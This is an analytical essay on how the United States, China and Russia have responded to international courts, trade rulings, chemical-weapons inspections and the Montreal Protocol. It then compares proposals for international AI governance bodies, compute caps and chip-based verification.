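Two disputes between states, neither about human rights, show how the United States and China responded to losing in an international court. In April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for mining its harbours and supporting the Contra rebels. The United States had accepted the court's general jurisdiction in 1946 and promised to give six months' notice before ending that acceptance. Three days before Nicaragua filed, it tried to exclude Central American disputes with immediate effect. The court ruled that the six months' notice still applied. The United States then withdrew from the case and ended its acceptance of the court's general jurisdiction.

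In June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law and owed Nicaragua compensation. Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance, but the United States vetoed the resolution. The United States never paid, and a new Nicaraguan government dropped the claim in 1991.

The Philippines brought a case against China in 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. China had ratified the convention but excluded disputes over sea boundaries from compulsory judgment. It argued that the case was really about boundaries and sovereignty, and refused to take part. The tribunal disagreed, and ruled on 12 July 2016 that China had no legal basis for historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea. China called the ruling "null and void" and has kept its claims.

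Both governments had agreed to be judged, and both said that the case fell outside what they had accepted. China did not need a veto to block enforcement, because the Law of the Sea convention gives no institution the power to enforce a ruling. China stayed in the convention, whereas the United States withdrew its general consent to the court's jurisdiction, though it has still appeared in later cases under particular treaties. Neither record suggests that a great power will always obey a ruling that touches its military interests because it agreed beforehand to be judged.

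### Objections to the criminal court, and the replies

American critics say that a treaty cannot bind a country that has not joined it. They also say the International Criminal Court's rules have a perverse effect. The American background paper *International Criminal Court, Rome Statute* argues that a non-member government that kills its own people at home is beyond the court's reach unless the Security Council acts, while another non-member that sends peacekeepers to a member's territory exposes them to prosecution. The usual reply is that any country may try foreigners for crimes on its soil, and members have delegated that power to the court. The United States itself has no obligations to the court, but its citizens are subject to local law when they are abroad.

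This reply is strong when the accused is an ordinary soldier but weaker when the accused is a president. National courts may not try a foreign head of state who is still in office, so it is doubtful whether a member state can give the court the power to do so. The court's judges ruled in 2019 that such immunity does not apply before international courts, but many lawyers disagree with their reasoning, and the case concerned Sudan, which the Security Council had referred to the court. Several diplomats from member countries privately told van den Berg that the rule on sitting leaders of non-members could be clarified, though any such change might also protect Putin.

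Critics also object that nobody elected the judges. *Marco Rubio Announces Aggressive Action Against 'Rogue' International Criminal Court* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes a video in which Rubio complains of distant experts who "don't care what American citizens think". *The International Criminal Court vs. the American People* (Rivkin and Casey, 1999) warned that opponents could use the court as a political weapon against the United States. But the court may take a case only if national authorities are unwilling or unable to deal with it honestly, so the United States can usually keep a case at home by investigating it properly. Member governments also elect the judges and can dismiss officials, as they did in July 2026 when they removed Khan as prosecutor for serious misconduct. The United States has no vote in these decisions because it has not joined, though joining would give it only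 one vote among more than a hundred. Foreign judges would also still decide whether an American investigation had been genuine, which is the kind of final decision that Lodge wanted to keep in Washington.

American governments have not consistently applied their objection to the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction over citizens of non-member states. In March 2022 the Senate passed a resolution, co-sponsored by Rubio, welcoming the court's investigation of Russian conduct in Ukraine. In 2023 the Biden administration shared evidence with the court. Russia, like the United States, had not joined the court, so the investigation relied on the same territorial rule that the United States rejects for its own citizens. The 2026 demand is more consistent because it would exempt Russians as well as Americans.

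## Cases in which great powers accepted outside authority

The United States, China and Russia have all accepted some outside authority that they could not veto. They agreed to binding judgments in trade disputes, let international inspectors into their chemical plants, and joined a treaty under which a majority of members can tighten limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Because these cases were chosen to challenge the claim that great powers resist institutions they do not control, they can show that acceptance is possible but not how common it is.

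### Trade rulings without a loser's veto

Before 1995, a panel of experts could rule on a trade dispute, but the ruling took effect only if every government agreed, so the loser could block it. In the World Trade Organization (WTO), which began that year, members adopt a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. The loser could appeal to an Appellate Body of seven judges, whose decision was final. If the loser still did not comply, the winner could get permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods to match the harm.

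The United States wanted stronger trade rulings because other governments, particularly in Europe, had been blocking the ones it won. In return, other countries hoped to stop the United States from deciding alone when to impose tariffs. The same package included rules on patents, copyright and services, from which American companies expected to gain. The WTO could not change American law. It could at most authorise retaliation, and any member could leave on six months' notice. Even so, Senator Bob Dole wanted a commission of American judges to review rulings against the United States, with a vote in Congress on leaving if the commission found three bad rulings in five years. President Clinton agreed to support the idea, but Congress never passed it.

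The United States often obeyed WTO rulings it disliked. In March 2002 President Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003, the European Union prepared to retaliate against $2.2 billion of American goods, and Bush lifted the tariffs within a month. Antigua and Barbuda won a case over American restrictions on online gambling in 2005, but the restrictions stayed, and the country, with fewer than 100,000 people, could do little damage by retaliating.

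China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001 and has usually changed the measures it lost cases over. It ended its export quotas on rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, in early 2015 after losing a case the year before. Critics say that it sometimes complies mainly on paper. For example, it lost a case on electronic payments in 2012 but did not license a foreign card network to clear domestic payments until 2020.

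### How the United States stopped the appeals

Every member had to agree to an appointment to the WTO's Appellate Body, so any member could block one. The Obama administration refused a South Korean judge a second term in 2016, and from 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. By 11 December 2019 only one judge remained, and an appeal needed three. The Biden administration continued to block appointments, so party politics does not explain the policy.

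The United States complains that the judges created rights and obligations that governments had never agreed to. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that the United States recently listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Governments could in principle correct the judges by agreeing new rules, but WTO negotiations also work by consensus, and Stephen describes how disagreements between the rich countries and China, India and Brazil deadlocked them. The judges therefore had more freedom than the governments that created the WTO probably expected. The United States also disliked many of the results, especially rulings against its duties on goods that foreign companies sold too cheaply, so it is hard to tell how much it objected to the judges' authority and how much to losing cases.

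A country that loses a WTO dispute can in practice veto the ruling again, because it can appeal to an Appellate Body that has no judges, and the ruling cannot take effect until the appeal ends. Lester writes in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* that most panel rulings ended up in this "void". Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports 25 such appeals, but adds that many countries have chosen not to appeal so that rulings could take effect. Kanth reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026) that in February 2026 the United States itself appealed a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits to the body it was keeping empty. The old rule on adopting rulings formally survives, and in USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), American officials accepted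 that it would apply to a ruling between two other members unless either appealed first.

Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, says it is a myth that the system does not function. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports that members have brought 55 new cases since appeals stopped. The European Union says in EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026) that the WTO no longer guarantees a binding result. Both are right, because many governments still use the panels but none can be sure a ruling will take effect.

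In 2020 China, Brazil, the European Union and others set up an interim arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals between its members. China's membership is fairly good evidence that it still accepts binding trade rulings, although the United States has not joined and so cannot use the arrangement against it. On 24 November 2026, 132 WTO members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the empty seats on the WTO's Appellate Body, and the United States refused. It also objected to Brazil's request for a panel on additional American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent. WTO rules allow such an objection to delay a panel only until the next meeting that considers the request. But if the United States then loses, it can block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

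### Inspectors in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. In a routine inspection, they visit a site that a government has declared, examine equipment and records, interview staff and may take samples. The OPCW carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014, according to the American Chemical Society.

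Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection, in which the OPCW examines any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused government has no right to refuse. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that the OPCW's Executive Council can stop such an inspection only by a three-quarters majority. No member has a veto, so the accused government would need 31 of the Council's 41 votes.

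The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because it was giving up little of military value. In 1985 Congress had ordered most of the old American stockpile destroyed, and the convention would make other countries destroy theirs. American chemical companies helped design the inspections and lobbied for the treaty. The treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members, and the industry said that staying out could cost it up to $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26.

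Congress then kept more control than the treaty allows. Under the U.S. Code, the president may refuse an inspection of any American facility if he decides it may threaten national security. If a site's owner does not consent to a challenge inspection, the government must first get a criminal search warrant from a judge. The U.S. Code also forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis, although the OPCW relies on a network of approved laboratories for this. The president can reject individual inspectors, and no court may review his objection. The warrant requirement protects constitutional rights, and some other rules protect business secrets. But the president's power to refuse inspections leaves the final decision with the United States, as several of Lodge's reservations did.

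Nobody knows whether a president would use this power against a challenge inspection, because no member is recorded as requesting one. The OPCW announced in August 2001 that it had completed a trial challenge inspection in the United States. The United States has accused Iran of breaking the convention, and Cuba has accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay, but neither requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one after the chemical attack on Douma in April 2018, instead of launching airstrikes. Governments may hold back because a search that found nothing would embarrass them, or because the accused country might demand an inspection in return.

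Acceptance of the routine system has lasted longer. Russia finished destroying its declared weapons in 2017 and the United States in 2023, in both cases years late but with inspectors present. Russia has also stayed in the convention despite losing important votes. In 2018 the members gave the OPCW authority to identify who had used chemical weapons, despite Russian opposition, and in 2023 they failed to re-elect Russia to the Executive Council. Staying in the convention does not mean that Russia complies with it. The *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from Britain's Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, accuses Russian forces of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine and calls Russia the gravest threat to the convention.

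The OPCW is also short of money. In November 2026 it lacked a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mainly because of missing American payments (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). By October the United States had paid only 20 per cent of the €17 million it owed for the year, according to an estimate cited in *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (The Times of Israel, 2026). If it had paid no more by November, its debt made up about two-thirds of the gap. The OPCW planned to pause operations in December, perhaps including the destruction of weapons that inspectors had found in Syria since the fall of Bashar al-Assad.

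These arrears are weak evidence of resistance to the OPCW's authority. The State Department would not discuss specific payments but said that it valued the organisation's mission and the efficient use of its budget, according to HeadTopics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因* (2026). Unlike Senator Helms, who attached demands to UN dues in the 1990s, it has not publicly set conditions for paying. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, warns that the cuts endanger work the United States has long supported. That history of support suggests that the cuts reflect a general policy of spending less on international bodies.

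### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1999. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, foam and spray cans, and scientists had found that they damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Unlike the targets under the Paris Agreement, the cuts were binding and the same for every industrial country. The US Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 0.

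The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it nearly $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States made the same cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals alone, the benefits would still be about $1.4 trillion. These estimates ran to 2165 and depended on how officials valued lives far in the future, so they were very uncertain. But even if they overstated the benefits a hundredfold, the treaty would have brought the United States $36 billion in benefits, still more than its cost, while acting alone would have brought only $14 billion, less than its cost.

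Industry's position also helped. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and American producers expected further domestic limits, so they preferred a treaty that would restrict their European competitors too. In 1986 their trade association accepted the need for some international limit. DuPont, the largest producer, thought it could develop substitutes within several years if regulation created a market for them. The treaty also banned trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, which made staying out less attractive. China joined in 1991, after industrial countries agreed to create a fund to help poorer members pay for the change.

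The Montreal Protocol's voting rules give large countries some protection. Members try to agree by consensus, but they can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers by a vote that binds even those who oppose it. Under the original text, this took two-thirds of the members voting, and the countries in favour had to account for at least half of all members' consumption of the controlled chemicals. The United States and western Europe together consumed more than half, so they could jointly block a change. Since 1990 the two-thirds majority has had to include a majority of developing countries and a majority of industrial countries. Neither rule gives the United States a veto. It can, however, decline to be bound by limits on a new group of chemicals, because adding one requires a formal amendment that binds only the countries that ratify it. Members adopted such an amendment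 in 2016 for the coolants known as HFCs, and the US Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27.

Members of the Montreal Protocol have always tightened its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals by consensus, so nobody has tested whether the United States would obey a decision it had voted against. Russia's case is a partial test. In 1995 Russia said that it could not end production on time. Despite its objections, the other members called for limits on its exports of the chemicals. They also offered help to close its factories, and Russia closed them by the end of 2000. In China, the authorities tightened enforcement after monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped scientists trace new CFC emissions to the east of the country, and the emissions fell. The stations could detect the violation without inspectors entering China, which probably made the evidence easier to accept.

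The United States did not include the Montreal Protocol in its withdrawals of January 2026.

### Is this control by other means?

| | WTO rulings | Chemical Weapons Convention | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority given up | Final judgment in trade disputes | Inspection of chemical sites | A majority can tighten the limits |
| What the United States kept | Consent to each judge's appointment | President's power to refuse inspections | Consent to limits on new chemicals |
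| Main reasons for joining | Enforcing rulings it won, new trade rules | Disarming others, protecting exports | Health benefits, equal rules for competitors |
| Has acceptance lasted? | Until the United States stopped the appeals in 2019 | Yes, but with unpaid dues and alleged Russian violations | Yes |

In all three cases, powerful industries at home supported the agreement, and countries that stayed out would lose trade or the benefit of the rules. The worst decision the institution could make was also bearable. A WTO ruling might remove an industry's tariffs, and an inspection might expose a company's secrets, but neither was likely to threaten the country's defence. In the simple model of joining, *L* was small, *B* was large, and staying out was worth less than usual.

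The United States also kept a way to limit each institution's authority. Whether a safeguard counts as control should depend on what it allows, because if every safeguard counted, no case could contradict the general claim. At the WTO, the United States had power over appointments, but so did every other member. Between 1995 and 2019 it could not choose the result of a case or block a particular judgment, and it lost many times. For most of that period, then, it accepted outside authority that it did not control.

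The United States has blocked every new WTO judge for nine years, and 132 members have not been able to change its policy. A small country that did the same would probably have faced heavy pressure to stop. Great powers therefore seem able to accept outside judgment when its consequences are limited and they can still stop the arrangement if they dislike how it develops. The WTO's experience suggests that they may eventually use that power.

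### Proposals that nobody makes

The historical record is a biased sample of great-power behaviour because governments seldom formally propose an institution that they expect a great power to reject. They may also weaken a proposal until it is acceptable. In 1984 the United States called for chemical weapons inspections anywhere and at any time, but in 1991 it backed a version that let governments restrict what inspectors saw. The treaty that all five permanent members of the UN Security Council joined was weaker than the 1984 proposal. Someone who studied only surviving institutions would count the treaty as a case of acceptance and miss the stricter inspections that these powers might have refused.

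Suppose a great power would accept 40 of 100 possible institutions. Its partners formally propose all 40 of these, but only 10 of the other 60. The power then accepts 40 of 50 proposals, or 80 per cent, although it would accept only 40 per cent of all the possible institutions.

Relying on famous cases creates the opposite bias. If historians write about 9 of those 10 refusals but only 6 of the 40 acceptances, refusals will make up 60 per cent of the cases readers see, compared with 20 per cent of all proposals. Stephen notes that governments founded at least 30 intergovernmental organisations between 1864 and 1914, including the International Telegraph Union. Such bodies get much less attention than the American refusal to join the League of Nations.

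The two biases may not cancel out, and nobody knows how large either one is. Comparing early drafts with final treaties would help, because it can show which of an institution's powers a government insisted on removing before it joined. The comparison would still miss proposals that officials dropped before writing anything down.

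## What proposed AI organisations would ask of great powers

Proposals for international AI organisations range from a panel that writes reports to an agency that could order a country to switch off its data centres. Lewis Ho and colleagues described four models in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). A commission would build expert agreement on the risks and benefits of advanced AI. A governance organisation would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps check that they comply. A partnership of governments and companies would develop advanced systems and spread access to them. A safety project would give researchers computing power and access to models. None of the four was designed to stop anyone from building more capable systems. Some proposals from 2025 and 2026 include organisations that would stop such development, which would need far more authority.

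### Panels and certificates

A scientific panel requires the least of a great power. The UN already has one for AI. Its experts read published research and whatever information companies choose to share. Members do not have to follow any rules or stop doing anything. A government that dislikes the findings can ignore them, and may be able to change the wording if member governments approve the summaries, as they do at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

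A standards body asks for more, because somebody has to judge whether a country meets the standard. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation modelled partly on the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. It would certify countries and leave them to regulate their own companies, so its assessors would mostly examine laws and regulators' files rather than the models themselves. A great power could do without a certificate unless certified countries restricted trade with uncertified ones. In that case it might react as the United States did when a majority at the International Maritime Organization was about to adopt a charge on shipping emissions.

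### An inspection agency and a chip agreement

An inspection agency would look at companies and data centres directly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. The new agency would set safety standards for frontier AI, monitor whether countries and companies met them, and help other countries share in the benefits. It would not try to prevent frontier development. A company planning a very large training run would have to notify its government, assess the risks, protect the model from theft and let independent evaluators test it. Members would have to stop runs if companies skipped these steps.

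Belfield expects the agency to grow slowly. National AI safety institutes would first compare their tests, and governments would agree on common standards at AI summits. Compliance monitoring and trial inspections would come only later. He points out that the IAEA adopted its model agreement on inspections in the early 1970s, well over a decade after its founding.

The penalty would come from a second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield thinks the threat would be powerful because chips go out of date within a few years or even months, so a country could not rely on a stockpile for long. Production also depends on a handful of companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a small founding group would be enough. A country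 that came into compliance could buy chips again.

Withholding chips would work worst against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. American companies design the leading chips, so to punish the United States, its partners would have to withhold Taiwanese manufacturing or Dutch chipmaking machines. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea all rely on American military protection and would be unlikely to do so. Withholding chips may slow a large rival, but so far it has not stopped China from competing. China has faced American export controls on advanced chips since October 2022, yet *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the best Chinese models only about seven months behind the best American ones.

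Belfield expects China to stay outside the agency at first because of its hostile relations with the United States, its objections to the export controls, and American and allied fears of Chinese spying. He argues that the chip agreement would at least give China a way to regain access to chips. But China would have to accept standards written by its rivals before it could buy chips from them again. The United States would be inspected by friendly countries and would have great influence as the largest member, although Belfield does not specify a voting rule.

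Critics have raised three objections to copying the IAEA: governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, software is harder to control than uranium, and the IAEA itself failed. Belfield replies that tests of new models will provide evidence about the danger, that training them takes enormous and visible data centres, and that the IAEA has been a success according to most assessments. The argument about data centres depends on the most capable systems continuing to need more computing power. Belfield acknowledges that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, changed that.

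### A laboratory run by allies

Belfield also proposes a joint laboratory, in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would train the most advanced models together. He estimates that by 2030 the data centre for a single leading model could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which allies could share. His main precedent is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with several allies.

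He considers three ways for the laboratory's members to make decisions: unanimity, one vote each, or votes weighted by contribution, as at the IMF. All three risk either deadlock or the United States being outvoted, so he expects the American government to take most decisions after consulting the others. Allies could object or withdraw. The computers would be in the United States, and its security agencies would protect them.

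The laboratory might eventually get first, or even exclusive, claim to the newest chips. Private developers would then have to join it or build smaller models. American companies would lose a good deal of independence, but Washington would stay in charge, so the United States would probably find this the easiest of the stronger designs to accept, though it is the hardest for China. Belfield calls a joint American and Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable" because of the risk of theft, and admits that China could feel threatened by an allied one. He suggests sharing edited safety test results with outsiders and perhaps letting them inspect the site.

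### The draft treaty on superintelligence

The most demanding proposals would halt the development of more capable AI. One is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That 2025 book is by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. The draft treaty defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its drafters say they are not experts in international law and that their numbers are guesses.

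The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council. Five seats would be reserved for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the agency's other members would elect the remaining ten. Each council member would have one vote, and none would have a veto. If all 15 voted, ordering an inspection would take eight votes and appointing the agency's head would take ten. Blocking an appointment would therefore take six votes, one more than the five permanent members have together.

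The limits on training depend on the number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The country reports the run in advance, and the agency can refuse or pause it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

Belfield says that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The ban would start at a twentieth of that, so American and Chinese companies would both have to stop training their leading models.

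To keep companies from training in secret, members would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations at that speed, or four years at a more realistic half speed. Even at half speed, a hidden group of this size could pass the lower threshold of 10²² in about two weeks, so the limit mainly protects against larger runs.

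A fixed limit on computing power would also weaken over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take less than 4 × 10²². The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips. The agency's head could tighten the thresholds immediately in an emergency, and a majority of the council could make the change permanent. A country that joined would accept limits that others could later lower without its consent, though it could veto amendments to the treaty itself.

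For a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a government would have to give inspectors the training code, supervised access to the data and, on request, copies of the model. Inspectors would also monitor large data centres continuously. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the country would have to switch the chips off. The agency could inspect suspected secret sites on 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in each country.

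If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the country to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Any member with credible evidence could take protective action as a last resort. The council would review it only afterwards, and other members would promise not to retaliate. A veto in the UN Security Council could not prevent any of this. The Baruch Plan would similarly have removed the veto over punishment.

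A member could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. But it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and other countries could still attack it if they had evidence that it was building superintelligence. Countries that never joined would face the same threat and could not normally buy AI chips. In the simple model of joining, these terms reduce *U*, the value of staying out, instead of making membership more attractive. That might push a middle power to join, but the United States and China could deter an attack with nuclear weapons, so the threat would put much less pressure on them.

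### A version with two vetoes

The version by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute keeps the thresholds but changes who decides. At first the executive council would have only two members, the United States and China. They would have to agree on every new decision, including inspections of suspected sites, and each could veto the technical staff. Other countries could join the agreement, and the council could add members later.

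This removes the danger of being outvoted, but it weakens inspections. Suppose the United States suspected a hidden data centre in China. Under the book's draft it would need seven other votes to send inspectors, while under this version it would need China's agreement. The two governments would have to rely largely on their own satellites, spies and informants, and the proposal explicitly supports such efforts. If one caught the other cheating, it could leave or impose sanctions, but the council could not act without the accused government's agreement.

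These vetoes would reduce every other country's influence. France or India would have to accept limits on training, research and chips without a vote on any of them. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to use their influence to bring in nearly all other countries, offering help such as security and access to permitted AI, and imposing sanctions if necessary.

The paper also acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead in AI and that inspections might leak sensitive information. It accepts that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree, and suggests starting with transparency measures and building up to the full agreement in stages.

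### A limit that expires

Finke asks how such an agreement should end, a question he says has received little attention. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computing power used to train a model, and that some less advanced countries have stayed out. He also assumes that the parties cannot switch off one another's chips, so they would comply mainly because cheating would damage their reputations.

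He distinguishes conditions for raising the cap from conditions for ending the agreement. He judges a condition above all by how well it reflects whether AI has become safe to develop, and then by how much sovereignty it leaves to governments, how easily they can verify that it has been met, and whether older treaties have used something similar. None of the treaties he surveyed, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, specifies conditions that would show it had achieved its purpose. They mostly deal with what happens when one member wants to leave early.

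Several attractive conditions for lifting limits on AI would reduce governments' control. The parties could let a council of experts decide when AI was safe enough, but a government that weighed the risks differently might then have to accept a decision it opposed. They could instead wait until countries had set up a joint global AI project, but any country the project needed could then keep the limits in force for everyone by refusing to join.

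Finke therefore recommends that the agreement last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would have to agree to them. If they could not, they might extend the agreement by two years or end it. An extension would also need agreement, so any party that wanted the cap to lapse could probably just wait, unless the parties adopted Finke's alternative of letting only some of them decide.

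The expiry date makes joining less risky for a great power because a bad deal would last only a few years. But companies that expected the cap to end could spend those years preparing for a race, and they would know when to lobby against renewal. The United States might also have a smaller lead when the cap expired, since a common cap would hold back the leader more than the countries behind it.

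A party could leave sooner, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke bases this period on the time an outsider would need to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so if the notice period were longer, members might still be bound when the outsider started training. In a sample of 86 agreements, only about 28 per cent had notice periods of four months or less.

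Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider could catch up, partly because he thinks the Washington Naval Treaty was fairly successful. But that treaty let a member end it with two years' notice after a minimum term, and Japan did so at the first opportunity. Evidence on exit clauses in other organisations also counts against leaving out the right to withdraw, since states that can be outvoted seem to want that right before they join.

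| | AI agency and chip agreement | Draft treaty | Temporary cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Belfield | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Finke |
| Who decides? | No voting rule for the agency | A 15-member council, mostly by majority | The parties, by agreement |
| Who can block? | Chip-producing countries can withhold exports | No single country, except on amendments | Probably any party |
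| What would inspectors see? | Test results, whether chips are in use, later some equipment | Code, data, models and chip use | Left open |
| What must a member stop? | Frontier training without notice or tests | Large training runs and much AI research | Training above the cap |
| What happens to a violator? | It loses access to new chips | It may lose chips or face sanctions or attack | Its reputation suffers, and others may impose sanctions |
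| How can it leave? | No set procedure | 12 months' notice, after giving up or disabling its chips | 4 months' notice, or when the cap expires |

### Checks that reveal little

All the stronger proposals face the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspections good enough to catch cheating may also expose secrets. One response is to let rivals check each other, as the United States and Russia did under New START. The draft treaty forbids members from interfering with one another's satellites or hiding things from them. The country requesting an inspection and the country being inspected would both have to approve the inspectors. This protects a great power from a hostile inspection team but also gives the accused country some influence over who investigates. Countries without good satellites or spies would have to trust what larger countries told them.

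The other response is to build the checks into the chips. Belfield describes several methods that would reveal little about what a chip is computing:

- An auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run.
- An auditor measures how long a chip takes to reply, in order to check its location. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres.
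- Manufacturers limit how fast chips can exchange data, so that nobody can combine them into a cluster large enough for frontier training.
- A chip works only while it receives regular electronic permission, or starts a large training run only after several governments have approved it.

The last method would give each of those governments a veto over the others' training runs. It could make a treaty almost self-enforcing, but a country that depended on AI for its economy or defence would be letting a rival help decide whether its computers worked. China would probably object even more if the chips were American designs, because it would have to trust that they contained no hidden controls.

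Scher and colleagues warn that the technology for remote checks is also at an early stage, and that owners could defeat the checks by refusing to update a chip whose location nobody knows. They would therefore begin by tracking down existing chips and giving inspectors continuing physical access to them. Less intrusive methods might replace some of this later, but a great power would have to accept the tracking and physical access first.

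### Starting without the great powers

Smaller countries have begun to propose institutions without waiting for the United States and China. On 21 September 2026 President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It was backed by 22 leaders from 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and South Africa (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026), though some news reports counted 22 countries. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

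The leaders want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems pass certain thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026). The call is not binding and leaves the thresholds, voting rules and penalties for later negotiation.

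Some of this vagueness is deliberate. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the organisers chose not to ask for a pause or a slowdown, and that Stubb hopes both the United States and China will join. He would prefer a body within the UN but has left its form open, because some governments have reservations about the UN. A great power could therefore endorse the call without accepting any authority over its companies, and its signature would be little evidence of whether it would accept inspectors later.

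The signatories could on their own refuse to let companies sell untested models in their markets, much as ports could have made American ships comply with the IMO's rules. They also have some leverage over chipmaking, because they include the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need. But the United States might respond to restrictions on American AI companies with threats like those it made over the shipping charge.

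Singapore, whose prime minister signed the call, has suggested a framework convention. In this kind of treaty, governments first agree on general aims and regular meetings, and leave binding duties to later protocols that each government can join or refuse. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer committed its members mainly to research, and the binding cuts of the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. Smaller countries could start such a convention for AI, and great powers would give up little by joining.

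The climate negotiations show the weakness of agreeing on a general convention first and binding limits later. The United States readily joined the 1992 convention but refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol that followed. Finke also objects that AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned. He would therefore start with binding limits and then research when to relax them. This would avoid years of unrestricted development while governments negotiated, but the great powers would have to accept the hardest obligation at the start.

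## How the United States and China have treated AI bodies so far

The international AI bodies that governments have created so far can study, discuss and advise, but they cannot enter a data centre or stop a training run. Even so, since 2024 the United States has gone from sponsoring UN work on AI to voting against it. China has supported the UN's bodies and founded its own organisation.

### From sponsor to opponent

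On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which more than 120 countries, including China, had co-sponsored. It encouraged governments to develop safeguards and to help poorer countries use AI, but it was not binding and created no new body. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, also without a vote, which urged governments to widen developing countries' access to AI. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that 140 countries supported it.

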